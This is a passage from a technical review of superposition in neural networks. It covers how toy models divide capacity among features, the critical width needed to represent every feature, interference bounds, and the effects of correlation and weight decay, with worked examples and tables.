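L = Σᵢ[(κ − 1)(qᵢ − vᵢ)² − 2qᵢ² + 2qᵢ²/Cᵢ].

Each feature's contribution now depends only on its own length and its own capacity, and its marginal benefit is 2(qᵢ/Cᵢ)². Equal marginal benefits therefore mean equal ratios qᵢ/Cᵢ. Scherlis and colleagues write λ for the common ratio, so the price of capacity is 2λ², but it is easier to work with λ itself. When each length has its best value,

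qᵢ/Cᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ).

This ratio equals (κ − 1)vᵢ/2 at zero capacity and vᵢ at full capacity. If κ is above 3, it falls as capacity grows, so returns diminish. The best division drops a feature when (κ − 1)vᵢ/2 is below λ, because even the first bit of capacity is worth less than its price. It gives the feature a dedicated dimension when vᵢ is above λ, because even the last bit is worth more. In between, the feature shares dimensions and has capacity

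Cᵢ = [(κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (κ − 3).

Features that share neurons can differ in importance by at most a factor of (κ − 1)/2. This factor is 3 at κ = 7 and shrinks to 1 as κ falls to 3. When κ is 3 or less, returns no longer diminish, and it is optimal to keep the m most important features and drop the rest.

### Four features in two dimensions

Suppose that κ = 7, which corresponds to evenly spread features active on about 26% of inputs, and that a layer with two dimensions has four candidate features, of importance 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The capacity formula becomes 1.5v/λ − 0.5. To find λ, we guess which features share and then check the guess. If the most important feature has its own dimension and the least important has none, the features of importance 0.6 and 0.4 must divide one dimension:

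(0.9/λ − 0.5) + (0.6/λ − 0.5) = 1.

This gives λ = 0.75 and shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The guess is consistent because the top feature's importance, 1.0, is above 0.75, and the bottom feature's value, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, is below it. The capacities are therefore 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

In the network itself, one neuron computes x₁². The other computes (0.72x₂ + 0.47x₃)², which is roughly

0.53x₂² + 0.23x₃² + 0.69x₂x₃.

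The correct coefficients for the two squares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the network underestimates both features, especially the less important one, and adds a product that should not be there. Its expected loss is 0.93. Keeping only the top two features would give a loss of 1.2, of which 0.96 comes from dropping the feature of importance 0.4.

At κ = 3, keeping the top two features gives a loss of 0.4. The shared code does worse, because its spurious product alone adds 0.47 at any kurtosis. The best capacities are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0.

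The table shows the best division for several values of κ, with the corresponding firing probability for evenly spread features.

| κ | p | λ | Capacity at v = 1.0 | v = 0.6 | v = 0.4 | v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 0.6 or more | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
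| 43 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A kurtosis κ above 3 makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. When κ is between 3 and 4, the feature of importance 0.4 still gets no capacity, because the first small amount it received would be worth less than the last small amount held by the feature of importance 0.6. In general, the most important dropped feature starts to share with the least important stored one when κ exceeds 1 plus twice the ratio of the stored feature's importance to the dropped feature's, which here is 1 + 2 × (0.6 / 0.4) = 4.

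The fourth feature receives capacity once κ exceeds 9. When the two middle features share one dimension, λ is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). The value of the first increment of capacity for the fourth feature is (κ − 1)/10 on the same scale, which is greater than λ when κ + 1 exceeds 10. At κ = 15, the fourth feature has about a twelfth of a dimension, and the feature of importance 0.6 has lost the most capacity to it.

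Above a kurtosis of κ = 21, even the most important feature starts to share its dimension with others. It would have kept its own dimension at any kurtosis if its importance had been at least 1.2. This threshold is the total importance of the other features divided by the one dimension left for them. At very high kurtosis, the capacities of features that share dimensions become proportional to their importances.

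### Eigenspaces and leverage scores

The allocation rule works only if every possible division has a matrix W that produces it, and Scherlis and colleagues proved that one always exists. In part of the proof, they split a share by replacing a direction w with two parallel ones, w·cos θ and −w·sin θ, and choosing θ to set the proportion. In the four-feature example, this splits one dedicated dimension into shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

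They also proved that in any layer whose capacities add up to m, the features fall into groups at right angles to one another. Within each group, the directions spread evenly through the group's subspace, forming what mathematicians call a tight frame, so a feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) credits the result for several groups to Ivanov and colleagues, although the earlier theorem by Scherlis and colleagues is equivalent.

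Ivanov and colleagues add a way to find these groups in any weight matrix and to measure how far a feature is from belonging to just one. They look at the eigenspaces of F, the subspaces in which F multiplies every vector by the same number, called the eigenvalue. Capacity equals the leverage score only if the feature's direction lies within one eigenspace. In their example, a three-dimensional layer represents "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" as opposite directions perpendicular to that plane. F has eigenvalue 3/2 in the plane and 2 along the remaining axis. For unit-length directions, capacity is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so each hand sign has capacity 2/3 and each side of the coin has 1/2. These capacities add up to three, the number of dimensions in the layer.

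Each of the two directions 60 degrees apart has components in two eigenspaces of F. The eigenvalue is 3/2 along the line halfway between the directions and 1/2 at right angles to it. Each feature has a capacity of 0.8 but a leverage score of 1, because a linear decoder that doesn't have to read along the feature's own direction can separate the two values exactly. The ratio of capacity to leverage score, here 0.8, depends only on how widely a feature's direction spreads over different eigenvalues.

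Leverage scores always add up to the rank of W, so their total doesn't measure how well a layer uses its dimensions. They can also change abruptly. Two unit-length directions one degree apart each have a leverage score of 1, but both scores fall to 1/2 if the directions coincide. Their capacities are about 1/2 in both cases. Leverage scores are therefore better for measuring what an ideal linear decoder could recover without noise, while capacity is better for measuring how much the directions interfere with each other. Guo and colleagues use leverage scores, computed from directions scaled to unit length, to estimate how many dimensions a feature occupies.

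To find out how close trained networks come to the bound, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, widths from 16 to 512, and 50 levels of sparsity. In all of them, the capacities added up to nearly m, with small shortfalls at high sparsity, where a few features spread over many eigenspaces. This supports the assumption that the best division uses all the available capacity, in a different model from the one Scherlis and colleagues solved. But because every feature had the same importance, these runs don't test how a network divides capacity between important and unimportant features. Ivanov and colleagues verified only in toy models that capacity is nearly full, and they think their results are tidy partly because the autoencoder uses the same matrix to store and read features.

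Features may share dimensions for two reasons. Unrelated features may overlap to save space, while others, such as the days of the week, may lie in a common subspace because the network needs the relations between them. Capacity is the same in both cases, but the allocation rule applies only to the first because it counts all overlap as error.

### Trained networks and other models

The capacity formula describes the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Scherlis and colleagues therefore trained small networks with six features and three neurons, giving five features an importance of 1 and varying the importance of the sixth. At κ = 7, the formula predicts that the best network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below about 0.45 and gives it a dedicated dimension if its importance is above about 1.67. The trained networks followed the predicted pattern. As the sixth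 feature's importance rose, they switched abruptly from dropping it to giving it a dedicated dimension when kurtosis was low, and changed gradually when kurtosis was high. The same general pattern appeared when squaring was replaced in both the network and the target with ReLU or with GELU, a smoother function similar to ReLU.

The toy autoencoder only partly matches this pattern. Over a wide range of importance and sparsity, the capacity of the varied feature stays near 1/2 instead of changing gradually. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can share a dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other, which does not happen in the quadratic model. The threshold above which a feature gets its own dimension in one model therefore doesn't apply to the other.

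Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference to how features are grouped. In the quadratic model, the best squared lengths are already proportional to capacity, so all the features that share dimensions can belong to one large group, which allows capacity to be divided in any way. The autoencoder has to return every feature at its original size, and a single large group would tie a feature's length too closely to its capacity. Many small groups let the lengths vary more freely, but the capacities within each group must add up to a whole number. Two equally long directions that share one dimension therefore get a capacity of 1/2 each.

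The models also give different results for equally important features. In the quadratic model with κ above 3, each of n equal features gets a capacity of m/n, so the network drops none of them, however narrow the layer. In the toy autoencoders of Guo and colleagues, a narrow layer represents some identical features and drops the rest. If returns to capacity diminished from zero onward, dividing capacity equally would be at least as good as this split. The split therefore suggests that a feature in the autoencoder needs a minimum share of a dimension before representing it lowers the loss.

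## How wide must a network be to represent every feature?

If representing a feature lowers the loss only when the feature gets a minimum share of a dimension, a layer can represent all n features only when it is wide enough to give each of them that share. Guo and colleagues measured the width at which the toy autoencoder represents every feature and derived a formula for it. This width depends mainly on how many features are active at once, and only logarithmically on the total number of features.

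### From partial to full representation

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the data described earlier, with n = 10,000 equally important features and Ē = 50, and varied only the width m. Each feature's vector started with length 1 and a random direction, so if a network dropped a feature, it did so during training. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, with new data at every step. The results were the same in longer runs of up to 50,000 steps and almost identical across ten random seeds.

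In narrow layers, the features split into the represented and dropped groups, and their biases form the same two groups. As the width increases, more features join the represented group, until all 10,000 lengths form a single cluster. The smallest width at which this happens is the critical width, m*. For Ē = 50, the narrowest network Guo and colleagues plot that represents every feature has a width of 350. The fraction r/n, where r is the effective number of represented features, rises to 1 without a jump, so they call the change a continuous phase transition. It would be perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large network.

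Superposition also occurs below the critical width, since r is greater than m in narrower layers. The ratio r/m was highest near the transition. A layer of width 350 that represents all 10,000 features holds about 29 features per dimension. Opposed pairs hold only two per dimension, so most of these directions must overlap slightly with many others instead of strongly with one.

### Deriving the critical width

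The derivation compares the average squared error on a dropped feature with that on a represented one. For a rare feature that is dropped, the error is about the feature's second moment, p(v̄² + σ²), where v̄ and σ² are again the mean and variance of an active feature's value. In these experiments v̄ = 1, σ² = 1/3 and p = 0.005, which gives about 0.0067. This error doesn't depend on the layer's width, because the layer doesn't encode the feature.

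A represented feature suffers interference instead. On a typical input about Ē other features are active, and each adds its value, multiplied by its overlap with the feature in question, to the readout. Guo and colleagues treat this sum as Gaussian noise with mean zero. When n is much larger than m, the mean squared overlap between unit-length directions is at best about 1/m. If the layer represents all n features, the variance of the noise is therefore about

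Ē(v̄² + σ²)/m.

At m = 350 and Ē = 50, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.44, compared with an average active value of 1.

Most of this noise falls on inactive features, which outnumber active ones by about n/Ē to 1, or 200 to 1 here. The ReLU removes negative noise, and a negative bias removes most of the positive noise. The more inactive features there are for each active one, the larger the magnitude of this bias has to be. For very sparse features, the best magnitude is about √(2 ln(n/Ē)) times the standard deviation of the noise.

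The bias also lowers the output for active features. Lengthening the directions compensates only partly, because the bias subtracts a fixed amount while a longer direction multiplies the value, so the two can cancel exactly for only one value. The more the active values vary, the more error remains. When the features are sparse and the layer is wide enough for the noise to be small, the average error on a represented feature is approximately

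p · 2σ² · (Ē/m) · ln(n/Ē).

This error grows with Ē and shrinks as m increases. Both this error and the loss from dropping the feature contain the factor p, so p cancels when we compare them, and they are equal at a width proportional to Ē ln(n/Ē).

The critical width is twice the width at which the two errors are equal. Representing one more feature adds that feature's own error, but it also adds noise to the readout of every other represented feature. With r represented features, the total interference error grows as r², so the last feature to join adds twice its own error. Setting this equal to the cost of dropping the feature gives

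m* ≈ [4σ²/(v̄² + σ²)] · Ē ln(n/Ē).

With the values used in the experiments, the factor in brackets is exactly 1. For n = 10,000, the formula therefore gives a critical width of about 265 when Ē = 50 and about 69 when Ē = 10.

These figures give only a rough scale. The factor in brackets falls to zero if every active feature has the same value, which would imply that a layer of almost any width could represent all the features. In the experiments, however, the critical width was larger when active values varied less. Guo and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the nonlinearity of the loss. They obtained the right trend when they minimized the approximate loss numerically, without the simplifications for very sparse features. They therefore claim only that m* is of order Ē log(n/Ē), with a constant factor that depends on the distribution of active values. The experiments support this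 scaling, because the transitions lined up when they varied Ē and divided each width by Ē log(n/Ē). The width of 350 for Ē = 50 is about 1.3 times 265.

The minimum width per feature, m*/n, is about p ln(1/p). That is 0.026 dimensions at p = 0.005 and 0.007 at p = 0.001, so rarer features need less width.

The same calculation estimates how many features a layer keeps when it is too narrow for all of them. With the factor in brackets equal to 1, the best number is

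r ≈ m / (p ln(1/p)),

which is also the number of features that the layer could just fully represent if the others did not exist. Dropping some features makes the rest readable, because a dropped feature no longer adds interference when it is active. Giving all 10,000 features shorter directions would not have this effect, since it would weaken the signal along with the noise. The formula implies about 38 represented features per dimension at any width below m*, but in the trained networks this ratio varied with width. Guo and colleagues expect it to be constant only when ln(n/Ē) is itself very large, which they could not arrange in an experiment.

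### The loss on each side

Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. The loss per feature is then about

(Ē/n)(v̄² + σ²),

which is 0.0067 for Ē = 50. It is proportional to the number of active features and falls only slowly as the layer widens. Well above the critical width, all of the loss comes from interference, and it is about

(2σ²Ē²/(nm)) · ln(n/Ē).

Doubling the width now halves the loss, while doubling the number of active features almost quadruples it. For Ē = 50 and a width of 1,000, the formula gives a loss of about 0.0009, less than a seventh of the loss from dropping every feature. The measured losses on both sides followed these trends.

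In fully represented networks, the loss was slightly lower than the Gaussian approximation predicts. Guo and colleagues traced the difference to the shape of the noise distribution. Training cannot reduce the variance of the noise below the geometric minimum, but it can make large positive values rarer than large negative ones, which the ReLU removes. The benefit disappears as m/n approaches zero.

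The exact arrangement of the directions matters even less for the overall trend. In another test, Guo and colleagues froze the directions at their random starting positions and trained only one length and one bias, shared by all the features. The loss still fell with width along a curve of similar shape. This network could not drop individual features, so it didn't show the transition.

### Unequal firing probabilities

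So far every feature has been active equally often. Guo and colleagues next make the probability that feature i is active proportional to i^(−ε), a power law, while keeping Ē fixed. With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average feature, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

Layers below the critical width tended to represent the frequent features and drop the rare ones. As the width increased, the rare features were the last to be represented. When the feature probabilities were more unequal, the critical width was larger but the loss was lower.

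A feature's own frequency affects whether it is worth representing here, as it did in the pentagon, although it cancelled out in an opposed pair of 0/1 features. A represented feature picks up interference even while it is inactive, and a rare feature is inactive more of the time. It therefore needs a stronger bias relative to the noise, and that bias distorts its value more when it is active. In the formula above, the error on a represented feature, as a proportion of the error from dropping it, grows with the logarithm of n/Ē, which is 1/p when all features fire equally often. Replacing p with the rarest feature's own probability suggests why that feature needs the widest layer, and why m* rises as the features' frequencies become more unequal at a fixed Ē.

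The loss falls for two reasons. First, below the critical width, the network drops the features that would have contributed least to the loss. Second, among the represented features, the frequent ones take up more room, which Guo and colleagues measure by the leverage score. In a layer with many more features than dimensions, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others is about 1 divided by its leverage score, so a feature with twice the score receives about half the noise variance. Giving frequent features more room therefore reduces the noise that affects the most inputs. Frequent features also had shorter directions and less negative biases, since they needed less filtering. A calculation for small differences in frequency predicted the sign of all these changes but overestimated their size, as Guo and colleagues expected for a fivefold difference.

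When the probabilities are very unequal, dropped features can no longer be counted. The two groups of lengths began to merge when ε rose above about 1, and at ε = 2 the lengths varied continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest, even in narrow layers. These runs had only one active feature on average, because larger values of Ē would have required firing probabilities above 1. Rare features still had the shortest directions, but there was no clear cutoff for calling them dropped, and no critical width.

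### The minimum interference

The figure of 1/m for the mean squared overlap comes from the Welch bound, a result from 1974. Consider the n × n matrix of dot products between n directions of length 1. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues differ from zero, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at n²/m. This is also the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives

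mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For 10,000 features in 350 dimensions, the bound is 0.0028, so the typical overlap is at least 0.053.

Reading a feature along a different vector from the one used to store it does not avoid this limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same bound holds for any linear readout that returns each feature at its full size. Without that condition, a readout could reduce the interference by shrinking everything, which would not make any feature easier to detect.

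The bound is also easy to reach. In seven comparisons, Borobia and colleagues found that random directions, read out by their best linear decoder, had at most 1.0005 times the minimum mean squared interference. A trained layer's closeness to the minimum is therefore no evidence that training found a clever arrangement. They also prove that any excess over the minimum comes entirely from uneven leverage scores, that is, from some features having more room than others.

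They then measured 40 released weight matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of a language model. All 40 were further from the minimum than random directions, with values 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialized copy of a model had values only 1.0038 to 1.0065 times the minimum, so most of the unevenness reflects something the model learned. Unequal firing frequencies are one possible cause, because frequent features took up more room in Guo and colleagues' networks.

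### Nearly perpendicular directions and usable features

As n grows without limit, the Welch bound rises only to 1/m. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the layer's width. These two facts don't establish that a layer can keep adding features with almost no added interference, and the proof of the exponential growth shows why.

Garg and colleagues build each direction in a layer of width m from m random entries of +1/√m or −1/√m. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2), so the layer can fit about exp(mμ²/4) directions with every overlap below μ. A layer of width 10,000 can therefore fit about 70 billion directions with no overlap above 0.1.

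However, a readout adds up the overlaps with all the active features. If k features are active and their overlaps with another feature all have the same sign, the interference can approach kμ. With overlaps of 0.1, five active features can raise an inactive feature's readout to 0.5, halfway to the value it would have if it were active. To keep the interference below 0.5 with 100 active features, the overlaps must be below 0.005. The exponent mμ²/4 then falls from 25 to 0.06, and the construction no longer guarantees even two directions. (The layer still has its 10,000 perpendicular ones, of course.)

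This calculation assumes the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign, but the number of active features also limits a layer on typical inputs. Taking the constant in the critical width as 1 and solving for n gives

n ≈ Ē · exp(m/Ē).

With Ē fixed at 50, a layer of width 1,000 could represent about 24 billion features. But if Ē stays fixed while n grows, features must become rarer on average. With 24 billion features, the average feature would be active on only about one input in 500 million.

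If the added features are instead active as often as the existing ones, Ē = pn grows with n, and the critical width becomes n·p ln(1/p). The number of features a layer can represent is then only proportional to its width, about 38 per dimension for p = 0.005. The number can therefore grow exponentially with width only if the added features barely increase the number active at once. They must also be important enough to affect the loss, but a feature that appears in one input out of 500 million has very little effect on the average loss.

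### Typical inputs and worst cases

The expression Ē log(n/Ē) also appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a small number of linear measurements. A classical theorem in this field, which Garg and colleagues apply to neural networks, states that a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to exactly recover every input with at most k active features. However, the theorem's decoder is much more powerful than a neural network layer. It finds the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all the sets that could have produced the activations.

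A fixed linear readout needs far more room if it has to work on every input. For features with values between −1 and 1, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log n is enough to keep every readout within a fixed tolerance, and that at least order

(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary. The upper limit follows from the random directions above, with every overlap below the tolerance divided by k.

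The lower limit is harder to prove because a network may store and read a feature along different vectors. Garg and colleagues start from a theorem that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. In a layer that is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than the tolerance divided by k. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that some feature has this much interference with at least 2k others. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, so an input that activates those k features pushes the first feature's readout outside the tolerance. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function such as ReLU to the readout doesn't significantly change the result.

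The toy autoencoder has this kind of readout, yet it represents every feature at a width of order Ē log(n/Ē), which doesn't grow with the square of Ē. The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every combination of k features, including the most damaging, whereas training minimizes the average loss over inputs on which unrelated features are active together. Some of the overlaps between these features are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If each overlap is about 1/√m in size, k of them typically add up to √(k/m), compared with k/√m if they all have the same sign. Keeping the sum below a fixed tolerance therefore requires a width proportional to k in the typical case and k² in the worst case. Shi and colleagues point out that limits which seem to contradict each other often assume different decoders, distributions of feature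 values or permitted errors.

The difference is large in practice. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates the width needed when the set of active features is chosen first and the feature directions are then drawn at random. Without other noise, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k/τ²) · ln(2n/δ),

where τ is the largest error allowed on any feature and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 10 million features, 50 of them active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this width is about 8,600. The corresponding construction by Garg and colleagues, which has to work for every set of 50 features at once, needs about 740,000. In Vompa's simulations, with 512 to 4,096 features and 64 to 512 dimensions, a Gaussian approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate more closely the rarer failures became.

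These guarantees are for random directions, but *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* covers any fixed set of directions that fill the space evenly and have small overlaps. It uses the same encoding and readout as the toy autoencoder, but features are 0 or 1, and the aim is to identify exactly which ones are active. If each feature is active independently, a suitable bias achieves this on almost all inputs as long as Ē is well below m/log n. So the width again needs to grow only a little faster than Ē.

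The constants in this theorem are large. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, it guarantees success on 99% of inputs only at widths above 5,800, whereas Guo and colleagues found full representation at 350. Part of this difference may come from a loose proof bound, but the two criteria also differ. An input fails the theorem's criterion if the network gets even one of the 10,000 features wrong, while a low average loss allows frequent small mistakes. At the critical width of 350, the network represents every feature with a long direction, but not accurately, because the noise is still almost half the size of an average signal.

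The same paper also gives exact worst-case results. In the best arrangement, all overlaps have the same size, equal to the Welch bound. In 23 dimensions, for example, 276 directions can have overlaps that are all +1/5 or −1/5. When two features are active, the readout of an inactive feature is at most 2/5 and that of an active one is at least 1 − 1/5 = 4/5, so a threshold between these values always separates them. When three are active, the readout of an inactive feature can reach 3/5 and that of an active one can fall to 1 − 2/5 = 3/5, so no threshold works for every combination. When n is much larger than m, such an arrangement can handle any combination of up to about √m/2 active features, or 50 for a layer of width 10,000. With Gaussian random directions, the guaranteed number is smaller by a factor of about √(log n).

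The table compares how the required width grows under each of these requirements. The last column sets all constant factors to 1, so it shows only relative scale.

| Requirement | Order of the width | 10 million features, 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss in the toy autoencoder includes every feature | Ē log(n/Ē) | 610 |
| Exact recovery of every combination by a search | k log(n/k) | 610 |
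| Single-step readout works for almost all combinations | k log n | 810 |
| Single-step readout works for every combination | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | 7,800 to 40,000 |

Guo and colleagues suggest a connection between the first and third rows. The minimum width for a single thresholding step to recover features reliably is of about the same order as the minimum width for training to keep every feature. Above that width, a layer can represent every feature and still misread some combinations. If those combinations are rare in the training data, the errors add little to the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the network to prevent them. Vompa points out that a network may still need unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July", where familiar patterns of co-occurrence don't help.

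A deep network can also read out features in more than one step. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can carry out the kind of repeated correction that compressed-sensing decoders use. Such a network could in principle store features too densely for a linear probe or a standard sparse autoencoder to read, and recover them over several layers. The proof doesn't show that training leads transformers to do this.

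## How do correlation, regularization and noise change the selection?

The formulas for the critical width assume that features fire independently, but in real data many do not. A text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a text in French is rarely also in German. Correlation changes how often two features are active together, and therefore how much error they cause by sharing a dimension.

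### Two correlated features in one dimension

Suppose that two equally important 0/1 features are each active with probability p, and both active with probability q. If they are independent, q = p². A layer with one dimension can treat them in three ways:

- Opposed directions have an average error of 2q, in place of the 2p² for independent features.
- Merging stores only the sum of the two features, in one shared direction, and outputs half of it for each, as in McGrath's "confused feature" regime. The total squared error is 1/2 when only one feature is active and 0 otherwise, so the average error is p − q.
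- Dropping one feature and outputting its mean gives an average error of p − p².

For p = 0.01, the errors are as follows.

| How often the features coincide | q | Opposed | Merged | One dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| On 80% of the inputs where either given one is active | 0.0080 | 0.0160 | 0.0020 | 0.0099 |

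Two features that are never active together can share a dimension without error if they point in opposite directions. As the probability q that both are active rises, opposed directions produce more error and merging the features produces less. The two errors are equal at q = p/3, where p is the probability that each feature is active. If p is less than a third, dropping a feature is never best. Opposed directions are best when the second feature accompanies the first less than a third of the time, and merging is best when it does so more often.

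A merged feature is still partly dropped, because the layer loses the difference between the two values. If the features always fire together but take independent values between 0 and 1, merging leaves an error of p/12, compared with p/3 for opposed directions and about p/3 for dropping one of two rare features. The R² for each merged feature is then about 0.88, which looks like good recovery, even though the layer has no information about which value is larger.

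### Correlated features in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on correlated and anti-correlated features. In a correlated set, the features are either all zero or all active, with independent values. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time. Given two pairs of features and two dimensions, the networks put the members of each pair at right angles if the pairs were correlated, and in opposite directions if they were anti-correlated.

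Three correlated pairs of features can't all be at right angles to one another in two dimensions. In this case, the networks arranged the six directions as a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, which they do not do for six independent features. When the pairs were active on less than about 5% of inputs, all six directions remained distinct. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged into a single direction, and from about 25% upwards all three did. Above 50%, the solution matched a principal-component projection. Elhage and colleagues conclude that correlation favours merging and sparsity favours superposition, with mixtures of the two when features are both sparse and correlated.

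A wider layer can avoid much of this loss by overlapping features from different correlated sets. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. When only one set is active, its features hardly interfere, although the layer represents twice as many features as it has dimensions.

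### Two informal studies

A feature may also matter on some inputs and not on others. The forum post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether two features can share a dimension with less loss if they are never important at the same time. Its networks had 20 independent features and ten dimensions. The loss counted only errors in the first ten features on a random half of the inputs, and only errors in the last ten on the other half. The networks represented about 16 to 18 features, the same as with fixed importance. When the unimportant features were also set to zero, the networks represented all 20, and no two features from the same group of ten overlapped. The experiment was informal, with three random seeds per condition and results judged by eye.

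An unimportant feature still fires, so it corrupts the readout of the important one. A reader's comment on the post explains the result more simply. Because the choice between comedy and tragedy is random and unrelated to the features, the average loss is exactly half the loss with fixed importance, and the same weights minimize both. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the few runs.

It does depend on the network being unable to tell which kind of input it has. A network that could infer the genre might replace "repetition" with two features, "repetition in a comedy" and "repetition in a tragedy", and drop whichever one doesn't matter. The remaining features are anti-correlated and can share dimensions with little interference. The post suggests that real networks may do this where the context allows, but its experiments did not include a network that had to compute such features.

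A second informal post, *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gives the features within one model different firing probabilities. With five features in two dimensions, the networks kept at most four features and often about three, whereas networks with equally sparse features can keep all five. With 80 features in 20 dimensions, the Frobenius norm of W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 7.55 for equal sparsity and between 4.98 and 6.6 for unequal sparsity. The squared norm is roughly the number of features kept, which gives 57 for equal sparsity and 25 to 44 for unequal sparsity. The post does not report the mean number of active features in each run, so unequal sparsity may not be the only cause of the difference.

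In one of its tests, all features had equal importance, and the networks dropped the most frequent ones. This seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, whose narrow layers kept the frequent features first. One commenter suggests that the densest features were active on nearly every input, so the bias could approximate them. The arithmetic supports this. If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, dropping it causes an error of p/3 − p²/4, which is the same at p = 1 as at p = 1/3. The interference it causes when represented, however, keeps growing with p. In Guo and colleagues' main runs with unequal frequencies, the most frequent feature was active on about 2.5% of inputs, far below the range where this effect appears.

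### When overlap helps

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between correlated features can improve their reconstruction, whereas all the comparisons above treat overlap as a source of error or, at best, as harmless. In the smallest case, two features always have the same value and are represented by the same vector, of length 1/√2. Half of each feature's output comes from its own signal and half from the other feature's interference, so both outputs are exact.

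The same happens with many features if the data vary along no more than m directions. The best linear network then reconstructs every feature exactly, and the interference on feature i equals

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ,

which is precisely what a short direction leaves out. Real data vary along more directions than this, but often most of the variance lies along a few, so the interference is part signal and part noise. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove some of the noise.

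Prieto and colleagues used Wikipedia text to test this on realistic correlations with a known list of features. They made each of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, a 0/1 feature that is active if the word occurs in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training examples for the toy autoencoder.

For example, the network hardly reconstructed "Beatles" at all when it was the only active word. On real text, the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5, and in 81% of the held-out examples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The network had too little room to store the word separately, so it used related words to reconstruct it, while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the output for "Beatles" when those words appeared without it. But the network reconstructs such words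 poorly in unusual contexts. "Christmas" on its own produced an output of about 0.2 instead of 1.

Overlap of this kind also produced shapes that do not appear when features are independent. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often the months occur together in the text. No two directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered the features with an R² of 0.98. In a smaller experiment with 12 synthetic features whose correlations form a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, and those with six to ten arranged them in opposed pairs. At 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. The same data can therefore lead to merging, superposition or dedicated dimensions, depending on the network's width.

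With 0.5 as the threshold for recovery, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words from a single layer at m = 800, and only a nonlinear decoder could recover another 4,073. That presumably leaves about 5,400 words unrecovered. The directions of related words formed clusters even among words with an R² below 0.3, and in a layer of width 200 the science words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. A direction close to those of related words is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents the particular word and not just its topic.

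Correlation also weakens the link between width and the number of active features. When Prieto and colleagues used longer blocks of text, more words were active on each input, but fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance. If the features had been independent, having more active words would have raised the critical width. With the longer blocks, a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output.

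The clusters and circles appeared again with a second collection of web text, and in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had occurred so far. But Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when a network relies on helpful overlap rather than filtering. Their autoencoder also only has to copy its input. A task that depends on the difference between two correlated features would put more pressure on the network to separate them.

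### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step, which is roughly the same as adding a penalty γ‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. A single 0/1 feature of importance I, with no interference and no bias, shows how this affects selection. If its direction has squared length s, its contribution to the loss is

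pI(1 − s)² + γs.

The best s is 1 − γ/(2pI), or zero if pI is below γ/2. With I = 1 and γ = 0.01, a feature active on half of inputs loses 1% of its squared length, while one active on 0.5% of inputs loses all of it. The penalty on a direction's length doesn't depend on how often the feature is active, but the benefit of representing the feature is proportional to p. Weight decay therefore removes rare and unimportant features first, even when the network has room for them.

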